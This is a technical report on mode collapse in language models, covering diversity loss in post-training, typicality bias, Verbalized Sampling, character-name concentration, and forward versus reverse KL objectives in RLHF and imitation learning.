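| MATH, geometry | see above | 60% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | under 10% | 10% |

The large discrepancy is on MBPP, where the reported share suggests that most of the loss was errors and the averages suggest that most of it was not. A separate measurement of how much correct programs differ in grammatical structure supports the averages. On a scale where 1 means nothing in common, the average difference on MBPP fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53.

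The HumanEval figures also need caution. The paper gives the base model's success rate on these problems as 1.6 per cent in one place and 18 per cent in another. At either rate, the model rarely wrote two correct programs for the same problem, so its correct answers come from a small and probably easy selection of problems. This bias affects the other tasks less, because the base model succeeded more often on them.

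Even with these reservations, error removal clearly explains only part of the loss of variety. It explains little of the loss on format instructions, and perhaps a third or somewhat more on mathematics. Correct answers to school mathematics problems weren't very diverse even in the base model, which produced about 1.7 effective kinds, compared with about 1.3 in Think.

Stories have no correct answer, so the researchers couldn't divide the stories' loss of variety in this way. They used another language model to compare stories for quality, and it rated those from Think and Instruct above the base model's in more than 97 per cent of pairs. The effective number of kinds of story fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A reader who wants only one story is probably better off with the finished models, at least if the judge's ratings reflect what readers like.

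### Typicality bias

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the collapse to the people who compare answers for preference training. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If annotators do the same with text, they will favour a typical answer over an unusual one of equal quality, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

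In simplified form, they write the reward that annotators' choices imply as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality. The probability of the answer under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, is used to measure how typical it is. The reference model is the one that RLHF's penalty keeps the trained model close to. The strength of the bias is $\alpha$, and when $\alpha = 0$, annotators judge only by quality.

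RLHF then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty multiplied by its weight $\beta$. Mathematicians have an exact solution to this problem, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. With the biased reward, that gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

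The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which increases the share of answers that were already common. Suppose the reference model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. With no bias ($\alpha = 0$), perfect training leaves these proportions unchanged. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If the penalty weight $\beta$ is a quarter of $\alpha$, the exponent is 5 and the probability of the most common joke rises to 97 per cent.

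The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the annotators' preferences perfectly and that training has fully succeeded. The effect comes from the preferences, so better engineering would not remove it. Collapse may not require typicality bias, though. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al.) argues that the training objective can cause collapse by construction.

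Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using preference data that included HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's probability under a base model. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful, so their estimate of $\alpha$ was positive.

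That result is hard to interpret because correctness is only one part of quality. Text that a base model finds probable may also be clearer or better organised, and annotators would be right to reward that. Some of the estimated bias could therefore be good judgement. It would still cause collapse, but correcting for it would lower the quality of the model's output.

Typicality bias also can't explain all the losses in the Olmo comparison. It enters through preference data, but nearly all of Think's loss came during SFT, before any preference training. The two teacher models had already been through post-training and might have passed on a lack of variety that came partly from human preferences, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this. The formula also predicts that equally good answers keep their order of probability, with the reference model's most likely answer gaining the most. janus's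 random numbers didn't follow that pattern, although text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF directly and the identity of its base model was uncertain.

### Asking for a distribution

If preference training rewards the most typical answer, one remedy is to make a request whose typical answer is itself varied. A model asked for one joke gives its most likely one, but if asked for five it must also include less likely ones. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, in which the user also requests a probability for each answer, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A program can then pick one of the five at random, weighted by the stated probabilities. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internal scores.

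Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with an ordinary prompt. They found no loss of safety or factual accuracy, and more capable models tended to benefit more.

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the method with their own competing method. They sampled 30 responses to each of 100 story prompts, and did the same with a second benchmark that asked for continuations of books. They measured diversity by embedding distance and had two language models grade the writing out of 100.

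| Model and task | Diversity, ordinary prompt | Diversity, Verbalized Sampling | Quality, ordinary prompt | Quality, Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stories | 30.2 | 42.1 | 36.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, book continuations | 18.5 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stories | 29.9 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, book continuations | 16.7 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 35.0 |

Compared with the same post-trained model under an ordinary prompt, diversity rose by a factor of 1.4 for stories and up to 1.9 for book continuations. Quality rose too, so the added variety didn't come from worse writing. The comparison didn't include the base models, so we can't tell what share of the lost variety was recovered.

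The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not contribute much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking for all the answers in one plain list, on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers and the request in the user's prompt, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with the plain list and 87 per cent with probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92 per cent with the plain list and 94 per cent with probabilities. When the instructions were in the system prompt instead, Llama covered 83 per cent with the plain list and 89 per cent with probabilities. Most of the benefit on such questions seems to come from asking for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has already written.

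### Can changes at inference repair collapse?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without changing the model. Their main test was to suppress the chain of thought in the three Think models by giving them an empty block where the reasoning should go, so that they answered immediately. If reasoning first had been making the answers similar, variety should have returned.

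Turning off the Think model's reasoning did not recover variety on mathematics and code. The average distance between answers to school mathematics problems was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, while accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues describe the result as the same on every task, but in their own figures for summaries, variety rose. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323 in the finished Think model, close to the base model's 0.353. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The added variety came with worse summaries. On TL;DR, a language model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 38 per cent of the time with reasoning and 12.5 per cent without, compared with 26 per cent for the base model.

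So the experiment is good evidence that removing the chain of thought is a poor way to recover variety. It doesn't support a conclusion about every method at inference, since prompts that ask for several answers work quite differently. janus found that raising the temperature made text-davinci-002 incoherent before it made the output varied, but also that a prompt imitating a Python session brought back an even spread of random numbers. Together with the gains from Verbalized Sampling, that second result suggests post-training leaves some variety in the model that ordinary requests don't reach. These results don't show how much remains, and a prompt can't bring out an idea that the model has become unable to produce.

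Training can go further because it changes the model. Xu and colleagues collected candidate solutions from several teacher models and chose a set for each prompt that covered as many different approaches as possible. During training they also added random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens in the prompt. Because each prompt appears with several good answers and different noise each time, the model can learn to use the noise to select an answer, so new noise at inference leads to a different one. On stories, the Qwen model trained this way scored 41.4 for diversity, about the same as with Verbalized Sampling, but it scored 51.0 for quality, compared with 42.3 for Verbalized Sampling. Training on the same data without noise gave 40.1 for diversity and 41.8 for quality, so the noise improved quality more than diversity in this experiment. The comparison with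 Verbalized Sampling somewhat favours the trained model, which was trained on 10,000 prompts of the same kinds as the test.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* proposes attaching descriptions of meaning to pre-training documents, so that the model learns a broad distribution of descriptions. Developers would then preserve that distribution through post-training.

### Does banning a favourite bring up another?

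Language models overuse certain names for fictional characters, such as Elara and Elias. Banning those names leaves the model's other biases in place. Suppose a model names 30 per cent of its characters Elara, 20 per cent Elias and 15 per cent Mara, with 35 other names at 1 per cent each. Two characters from different stories will share a name about 16 per cent of the time. If you ban Elara and Elias and the remaining names keep their proportions, Mara rises to 30 per cent and the chance of a match is still about 10 per cent.

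*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studies how far this happens in 44,782 stories by 20 models. The stories were written in four languages, from written prompts and from images, under eight strategies for choosing names. The paper measures the chance that two characters drawn at random from the stories in one condition have the same name, which is the collision probability from the previous section, adjusted for a finite sample. It separates matches on known favourites from matches on all other names, counting a name as a favourite if it made up at least 2 per cent of a model's names under an ordinary prompt.

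The split showed that banning fixed lists of names shifted the repetition to other names. The models used previously common names less often and previously rare names more often. They also used more invented names, and the share of names that appeared in civil registries fell by more than half.

What worked much better was a method that the researchers call speculative naming. The model first writes a story with placeholders instead of names. It then proposes five sets of names with probabilities, as in Verbalized Sampling. A program keeps count of the names in the model's earlier output and in the current run, and gives each name a penalty equal to the larger of its two frequencies. If $\hat p_i$ is the model's stated probability for set $i$ and $s_i$ is the sum of the penalties of its names, the program chooses the set with probability proportional to

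$$\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the program avoids repetition. The program updates its counts after each story, so a name that starts to appear often soon gets a larger penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, the choice depends only on the model's stated probabilities.

On average, the chance of a match fell from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent. The effective number of answers rose from about 14 equally common names to about 250. Matches on known favourites stayed at zero, and the share of names found in the registries stayed close to its original level. Writing the story before choosing names from a verbalised list reduced matches by 89 per cent. Adding the running count brought the reduction to 95 per cent but required extra requests to the model for each story.

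The running count addresses a limitation that Verbalized Sampling shares with other prompts. The model doesn't see its answers to other requests, so it can offer five different names every time and still offer the same five to everyone. A single operator generating a large batch of stories can easily keep count, but an ordinary user has no record of what the model wrote for other people.

Names are also unusually easy to control, because a program can recognise a repeated name by comparing two words, and replacing it usually leaves the rest of the story intact. Plots are harder to control. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still collapsed in a model whose developers had used post-training techniques meant to preserve diversity. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether their approach would extend beyond names.

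## What do "mode covering" and "mode seeking" mean?

Mode covering and mode seeking are tendencies of training objectives (the quantities that training minimizes or maximizes), whereas mode collapse is a property of a model's output. Many objectives in effect move the model toward a target distribution. When the model can't match the target exactly, the objective determines what kind of mismatch remains. A mode-covering objective spreads the model over all the target's modes, even if some probability then falls on poor outputs between them. A mode-seeking objective fits the model to one or a few modes and leaves out the others. The standard examples are the two directions of the KL divergence.

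### Forward and reverse KL

Let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the model's. The forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

and the reverse KL divergence swaps the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Both formulas compare the two distributions outcome by outcome and then take a weighted average. *f-GAIL* (2020) explains that they behave differently because forward KL weights each outcome by its probability under the target, while reverse KL weights it by its probability under the model.

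Forward KL therefore penalises omissions. If the target often produces an outcome and the model almost never does, the ratio $p/q$ is very large and has a large weight. If the model can't produce the outcome at all, the divergence is infinite. Forward KL doesn't directly penalise the model for producing outcomes that never occur under the target, because those outcomes have a weight of zero. It penalises them only indirectly, because any probability the model gives them is taken from outcomes that the target does produce.

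Reverse KL penalises the model for giving outputs more probability than the target does. It is infinite if the model can produce an output that is impossible under the target. Each output is weighted by its probability under the model, so a mode that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum. The penalty for missing a mode is again indirect, because the missing probability goes to the remaining modes and makes them too likely.

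Suppose the target gives three outcomes, ordered from left to right, the probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. The target has a peak at each end, but the model can have only one peak. The model could spread its probability evenly across all three outcomes, or it could put 0.97 on the left, 0.02 in the middle and 0.01 on the right. The table shows roughly how much each outcome adds to the two divergences.

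| Fit | Divergence | Left | Middle | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | Forward | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| One-sided | Forward | −0.33 | 0.00 | 1.91 | 1.57 |
| Even spread | Reverse | −0.13 | 0.94 | −0.13 | 0.68 |
| One-sided | Reverse | 0.66 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.62 |

Lower totals are better. The even spread scores much better on forward KL, because the one-sided fit nearly omits an outcome that makes up half of the target. The one-sided fit scores slightly better on reverse KL. The largest reverse KL entry comes from the even spread, which puts a third of its probability on an outcome that the target produces 2 per cent of the time.

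A single-peaked model could do better than either fit. The lowest possible forward KL is 0.27, for the probabilities 0.49, 0.255 and 0.255. The lowest reverse KL is 0.37, for roughly 0.712, 0.144 and 0.144. The mirror images do equally well. Mode seeking is therefore a matter of degree, since reverse KL concentrates the model more than forward KL does but doesn't put all the probability on one outcome.

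### When the two directions agree

If the model in this example could have two peaks, copying the target would reduce either divergence to zero. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two directions have the same solution whenever the model can represent the target. Covering and seeking differ only when the fit is imperfect, for instance because the model has too few peaks or training stopped too early.

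Minimizing reverse KL sometimes produces a mode-covering fit even when the model is limited. If the valley in the example is shallower, with a target of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the even spread has a reverse KL of about 0.05, compared with 0.78 for the one-sided fit. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same effect when fitting a bell curve, which has one peak, to a target with two. The curve with the lowest reverse KL lay across both peaks, with its own peak in the valley between them. They warn that a language model fitted this way would be likely to generate text that is improbable under its target.

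You can see why by splitting reverse KL into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-H(q)-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x)$$

Here $H(q)$ is the model's entropy. It is subtracted, so a more spread-out model gets a lower divergence. The second part is large when the model produces outputs that are improbable under the target. Reverse KL leads to mode seeking only where the valleys between the target's peaks are deep enough for the second part to outweigh the first. When Omura and colleagues reduced the weight on the entropy from 1 to 0.6, their curve moved onto one of the peaks.

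### Where the terms come from

The terms come from variational inference, a family of methods that use a simpler distribution to approximate one that is too complicated to calculate with. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) describes the "mode-seeking property" of one group of divergences, which favour an approximation that represents a single mode. Following Frey and colleagues (2000), Minka calls these divergences exclusive and those that favour covering the whole distribution inclusive. Researchers also use other names for this contrast. They call reverse KL zero-forcing, because an outcome with no probability under the target must have none under the model. They call forward KL mass-covering, and also mean-seeking, because a single peak fitted to several tends to settle near their average.

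One of Minka's examples has two yes-or-no variables that always agree. Both are "no" with probability 1/4 and both are "yes" with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent, so it can't express the agreement.

- The forward KL solution makes each variable "yes" three quarters of the time. That gets each one right on its own, but the two now disagree in 6 cases out of 16, which never happens under the target.
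- The reverse KL solution makes both variables "yes" every time. It never produces an impossible combination, but it loses the quarter of cases in which both are "no".

Minka concludes that no approximation is "inherently superior" and that the choice depends on which properties of the target you want to preserve. In the example, reverse KL also has a local minimum where both variables are "no" every time. This solution is worse than the best one, but no small change improves it, so training that works by small steps can get stuck there. The mode a model ends up in may then depend on where training started as well as on which mode is biggest.

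In reinforcement learning, the distribution to be fitted is a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Chan and colleagues credit the contrast between the two divergences to Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook. They studied policies trained towards a target that gives higher probability to actions with higher estimated value. They also classify many established algorithms by the divergence each one implicitly reduces, and they place proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers have often used for RLHF, under reverse KL.

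Their mathematical results favour reverse KL, which has stronger guarantees that each update improves the policy. They also give a counterexample in which reducing forward KL makes the policy worse. In simple environments with continuous actions, such as choosing an angle, forward KL could lead to more exploration but also to a less successful final policy. With discrete actions, they found no significant difference. One plausible reason is that a policy over a short list of actions can give each action any probability, while a policy over angles often has a single bell-shaped peak. Language models also choose from a list, but the list is very long and they choose from it many times per answer.

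Chan and colleagues also found that the two divergences performed similarly on a set of standard benchmark problems. They suspect that most of the targets there had a single peak, so there would not have been several modes to cover or choose between.

### Two routes round an obstacle

Mode covering is dangerous in a well-known case from imitation learning, which trains a policy from an expert's demonstrations, without a reward. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each situation. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case of cloning a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering directions.

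Behaviour cloning minimises forward KL. If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width, this centres the curve on the average of the demonstrations. If half of them steer 20 degrees to the left and half 20 degrees to the right, the average is straight ahead, into the obstacle. The policy gives some probability to both of the expert's routes, as forward KL requires, but its most likely action is one the expert never takes. Minimising reverse KL instead centres the curve on one of the two routes. The car might then always pass on the left, which is safe but less varied than the expert's driving.

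Ke and colleagues also tested a case small enough to calculate exactly. An expert chooses between actions $a$ and $b$ with equal probability and never chooses $c$. The learner can always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or follow a mixed policy that chooses $a$ and $b$ with a small probability each and $c$ the rest of the time. If that small probability is 5 per cent, the mixed policy has a forward KL of about 2.3, while always choosing $a$ has an infinite forward KL because it never chooses $b$. Minimizing forward KL therefore favours the mixed policy, which takes an action the expert never takes 90 per cent of the time. Reverse KL is 0.69 for always choosing $a$ and infinite for the mixed policy, so minimizing it favours the single action. The two divergences differed in the same way in a small grid world with an undesirable square in the middle.

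These examples depend on artificially limited policies. A policy with two peaks could copy both of the driver's routes without aiming at the obstacle, so the danger comes from combining a covering objective with a model that is too simple. Ke and colleagues also tested larger simulated robots, where their reverse-KL method matched or beat GAIL, which uses a different divergence. But the demonstrations in those experiments had only one mode, so the results can't show that mode seeking helped. The researchers also mixed some of the true reward into training to get reliable results.

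Many researchers have nonetheless preferred reverse KL for imitation. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) uses reverse KL and reports the common argument that forward KL's averaging may be dangerous.

There is evidence that the direction matters less than this argument suggests. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) asked why newer methods beat behaviour cloning when demonstrations are scarce. The newer methods might do better because they are more mode-seeking, or because they match both the situations the expert gets into and the actions the expert takes in them. To separate these explanations, they built a version of a newer method that minimised forward KL. They concluded that matching the expert's situations contributed most to the advantage.

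### Which direction do language models use?

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning minimise a forward KL. The target is the distribution that the training text came from, and the divergence splits into two parts again:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)-H(p)$$

The entropy of the target, $H(p)$, doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the first part. That part is the average of $-\ln q(x)$ over texts from the target, and developers estimate it from the training examples. A text's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so minimizing this average is the same as training the model to predict each next token. Ghasemipour and colleagues give the equivalent formula for behaviour cloning, and supervised fine-tuning is in effect behaviour cloning with text.

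The model is penalised for omissions just as in the example with three outcomes. Suppose a continuation follows a prompt in 30 per cent of the training examples for that prompt, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Each time the continuation appears, it adds about 6.9 to the loss, so training raises its probability. But this only ensures that the model covers the training data, which may themselves lack variety.

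Reinforcement learning starts from a score for answers instead of a collection of good ones. Written out for one prompt, the quantity that RLHF tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[r(y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward over the model's own answers. The penalty is a reverse KL with the reference model in place of the target, and Omura and colleagues describe RLHF and DPO as mode-seeking for this reason. But because the reward also counts, the exact solution is the reference model reweighted by reward, as in the calculation for typicality bias. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) treats this reweighted distribution as the target and describes PPO as minimising the reverse KL to it.

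"Reverse KL" in RLHF can refer to the policy's distance from the reference model or from the target. Chan and colleagues draw a similar distinction between fitting a policy to a target and penalising it for changing too much. In this report, "mode covering" and "mode seeking" describe how the policy fits the target. The penalty matters indirectly, because it helps determine the target.

The choice of direction depends partly on what developers can sample. Estimating a forward KL requires samples from the target, and people have written plenty of text for pre-training. Nobody has a stock of samples from the reweighted distribution in RLHF, but developers can sample from the model and score the results, which is enough to estimate a reverse KL. Because training then uses only the model's own samples, an answer the model never produces has no effect, however high its reward would have been.

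Zhao and colleagues measured both divergences in small language models, comparing PPO with distributional policy gradient (DPG), a method that minimises the forward KL to the same target. When the target was toxic stories, each method did better on the divergence it was trained to minimise. PPO's reverse KL was 0.98, compared with 1.09 for DPG, and its forward KL was 1.32, compared with 1.12. On a second task, filling in text before a given ending, DPG was closer to the target in both directions, with a reverse KL of 13.3 against 19.4 for PPO and a forward KL of 4.9 against 14.1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that DPG did better here because it could learn from exact samples of the target, which were available for that task. How well a method can optimise its objective may therefore matter more than which divergence it minimises.

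Researchers have often blamed reverse KL for the sameness of chatbot answers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Beyond Reverse KL* that its mode-seeking property tends to reduce diversity, and they propose other divergences for the penalty. The direction of the KL can't explain the sameness by itself, because a model that can match its target doesn't lower the divergence by dropping any of the target's modes.

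## Is mode collapse just mode seeking?

No. Mode collapse is a property of a model's output, while mode seeking is a tendency of a training objective. A mode-seeking objective can lead to varied output, and a mode-covering objective can lead to collapse:

| Objective | Varied output | Collapsed output |
|---|---|---|
| Mode-seeking | A flexible driving policy trained with reverse KL copies both of the expert's routes round the obstacle | A policy with only one peak always passes on the left |
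| Mode-covering | Small models fine-tuned on thousands of human survey answers become about as varied as people | Olmo 3's Think model loses 62 per cent of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning |

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL, so mode seeking can't account for Think's loss.

A model can collapse even when it fits its target perfectly. The earlier joke-telling model, which tells one of ten jokes 90 per cent of the time, has a collision ratio of 8.1 against an even spread. If its target were the same narrow distribution, the forward and reverse KL would both be zero, so the choice between them in training would make no difference.

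*Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the common explanation that collapse comes from the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. It says this behaviour reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this explanation leaves out the target. In their view, even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would often produce a narrow model, because developers have set it a narrow target.

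### The target under a KL penalty

Written out in full for one prompt, with $q$ for the model and $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$, the penalised reward that RLHF maximises is

$$J(q)=\sum_y q(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

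This looks like a reverse KL, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$G(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(q)=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,G)+\beta\ln Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the model to $G$. The KL reaches its minimum when the model equals $G$.

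The ratio between the probabilities of two answers shows how narrow $G$ is:

$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. At $\beta=0.1$, the target makes the first answer about 2.7 times as likely as the second. At $\beta=0.01$ it is about 22,000 times as likely, and at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. A user would probably be happy with either answer, but a model that matched its target would practically never give the second one.

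Small reward gaps like this are normal in RLHF, because a learned reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the target as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

RLVR often gives every correct answer the same reward. The exponential factor then cancels, and the odds between two correct answers are the same as in the reference model. If one was 9 times as likely as the other there, it is also 9 times as likely in the target at every value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty doesn't change the ratio, even if the rarer answer is better.

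Whether the 9-to-1 case counts as collapse depends on what you compare it with. Its collision probability is 0.82, so its collision ratio is 1.64 against an even spread over the two correct answers and 1 against the reference model's own correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward answer to have a high probability, which is close to the even-spread standard, and by that standard the target is often collapsed. But when the correct answers have equal rewards, the target is no narrower than the reference model's distribution over those answers, so the target can't explain why a model's correct answers become more alike during training.

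### What β controls

It would be natural to think of $\beta$ as a dial for variety, with a stronger penalty preserving more of it. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it mainly decides which answers win when the better answer is also the rarer one. They simulated a model that chooses among 100 tokens, with two regions of high reward. One had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1.0, but the reference model preferred the first by about 6.7 to 1. These are the odds in the target at several values of $\beta$, from the formula above:

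| β | Odds in the target |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 for the common answer |
| 0.132 | Even |
| 0.1 | 1.8 to 1 for the better answer |
| 0.01 | About 10 billion to 1 for the better answer |

In the simulation, the trained model's preference did switch from one answer to the other between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Only one value of $\beta$ balances the two answers, and developers would have to know the rewards and reference probabilities in advance to choose it. With three or more good answers, usually no value balances them all. A very strong penalty does keep the model varied, but it does so by keeping the model close to the reference model, which also preserves the reference model's bad answers.

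An entropy bonus, which rewards the model directly for spreading its probability, has some of the same limits. If the bonus has weight $\eta$, the target becomes

$$G(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\;e^{\,r(y)/(\beta+\eta)}$$

The exponent on the reference model's probabilities is now below 1, which brings the probabilities of equally rewarded answers closer together. If $\eta$ equals $\beta$, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1. Typicality bias does the reverse, because it raises the exponent above 1. Differences in reward still change the odds exponentially, but they are now divided by $\beta+\eta$ instead of $\beta$. The bonus also flattens the whole distribution, as a higher temperature does, so it raises the share of unlikely nonsense unless the reward for nonsense is low enough to keep it out.

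### A proof that the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict all this. It trains a model to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning, using plausible wrong steps written by a second model. The second model would be of little use if it always made the same mistake, so an appendix is meant to prove that KL and entropy penalties prevent mode collapse.

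The proof starts from the same target distribution that GX-Chen and colleagues use. If the reference model gives every option a probability above zero, so does the target, because an exponential is always positive. The paper concludes that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero, however small.

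The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the weaker answer has a probability of about 0.0045 per cent at $\beta=0.01$. The target still has full support, but the weaker answer would appear on average once in about 22,000 samples. The paper uses a penalty weight of 0.01, but it also lists an entropy weight of 0.01, and with both the odds against the weaker answer would be about 150 to 1. A remark after the proof states that the distribution concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty weight approaches zero.

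Ordinary language models also have full support with or without a penalty, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Text-davinci-002 had full support even while it repeated that there is no one answer to the question of whether bugs are real. If collapse meant losing support, these models could never collapse.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) combines the two claims in a theorem. It assumes a reference distribution with full support over a set of solution strategies. As the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best grows relative to $\beta$, the optimum's probability on the best strategy gets arbitrarily close to 1. If the reference model finds two strategies equally likely, the formula for $G$ shows that the better one gets 99 per cent of the probability when the gap is about 4.6 times $\beta$, or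 0.046 at $\beta=0.01$. The theorem doesn't apply when strategies tie for the highest reward, as correct solutions often do in RLVR.

### Penalty and target are separate choices

So far the penalty has been a reverse KL. A developer who believes that forward KL preserves variety might use that for the penalty instead. This changes the target itself. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain, which means that $r(y)+\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/q(y)$ has the same value, $\Lambda$, for every answer. Solving for $q$ gives the new target:

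$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is slightly above the highest reward, at whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two equally likely answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 again, and suppose there are no others. At $\beta=0.01$, $\Lambda$ comes to about 1.00525. The table shows the share of the weaker answer under each penalty:

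| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | Practically zero | 0.5% |

Under the forward penalty, the weaker answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$, rather than exponentially as it does under the reverse penalty. That difference could matter a great deal to someone who draws hundreds of samples. But to someone who draws ten, both targets look collapsed at $\beta=0.01$. Their collision ratios against an even spread are about 1.8 for forward and 2.0 for reverse, where 2 is the maximum. When two answers have equal rewards, $\Lambda-r(y)$ is the same for both, so the forward penalty also preserves a 9-to-1 preference in the reference model.

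A forward-KL penalty also doesn't turn reinforcement learning into a mode-covering method. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, unless the rewards are trivial (all equal, for instance), improving the penalised reward is not the same as reducing a forward KL to any fixed target. The reward is still an average over the model's own answers, whereas a forward KL averages over the target's. You can minimise a forward KL to $G$ with supervised fine-tuning on samples from $G$. Some methods approximate this by sampling many answers and fine-tuning on those with high rewards.

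| Training method | Target | Divergence from the target that training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a reverse-KL penalty | $G$ | Reverse KL |
| Reward with a forward-KL penalty | $G_{\text{fwd}}$ | Not a forward KL to any fixed target |
| Supervised fine-tuning on samples from $G$ | $G$ | Forward KL |

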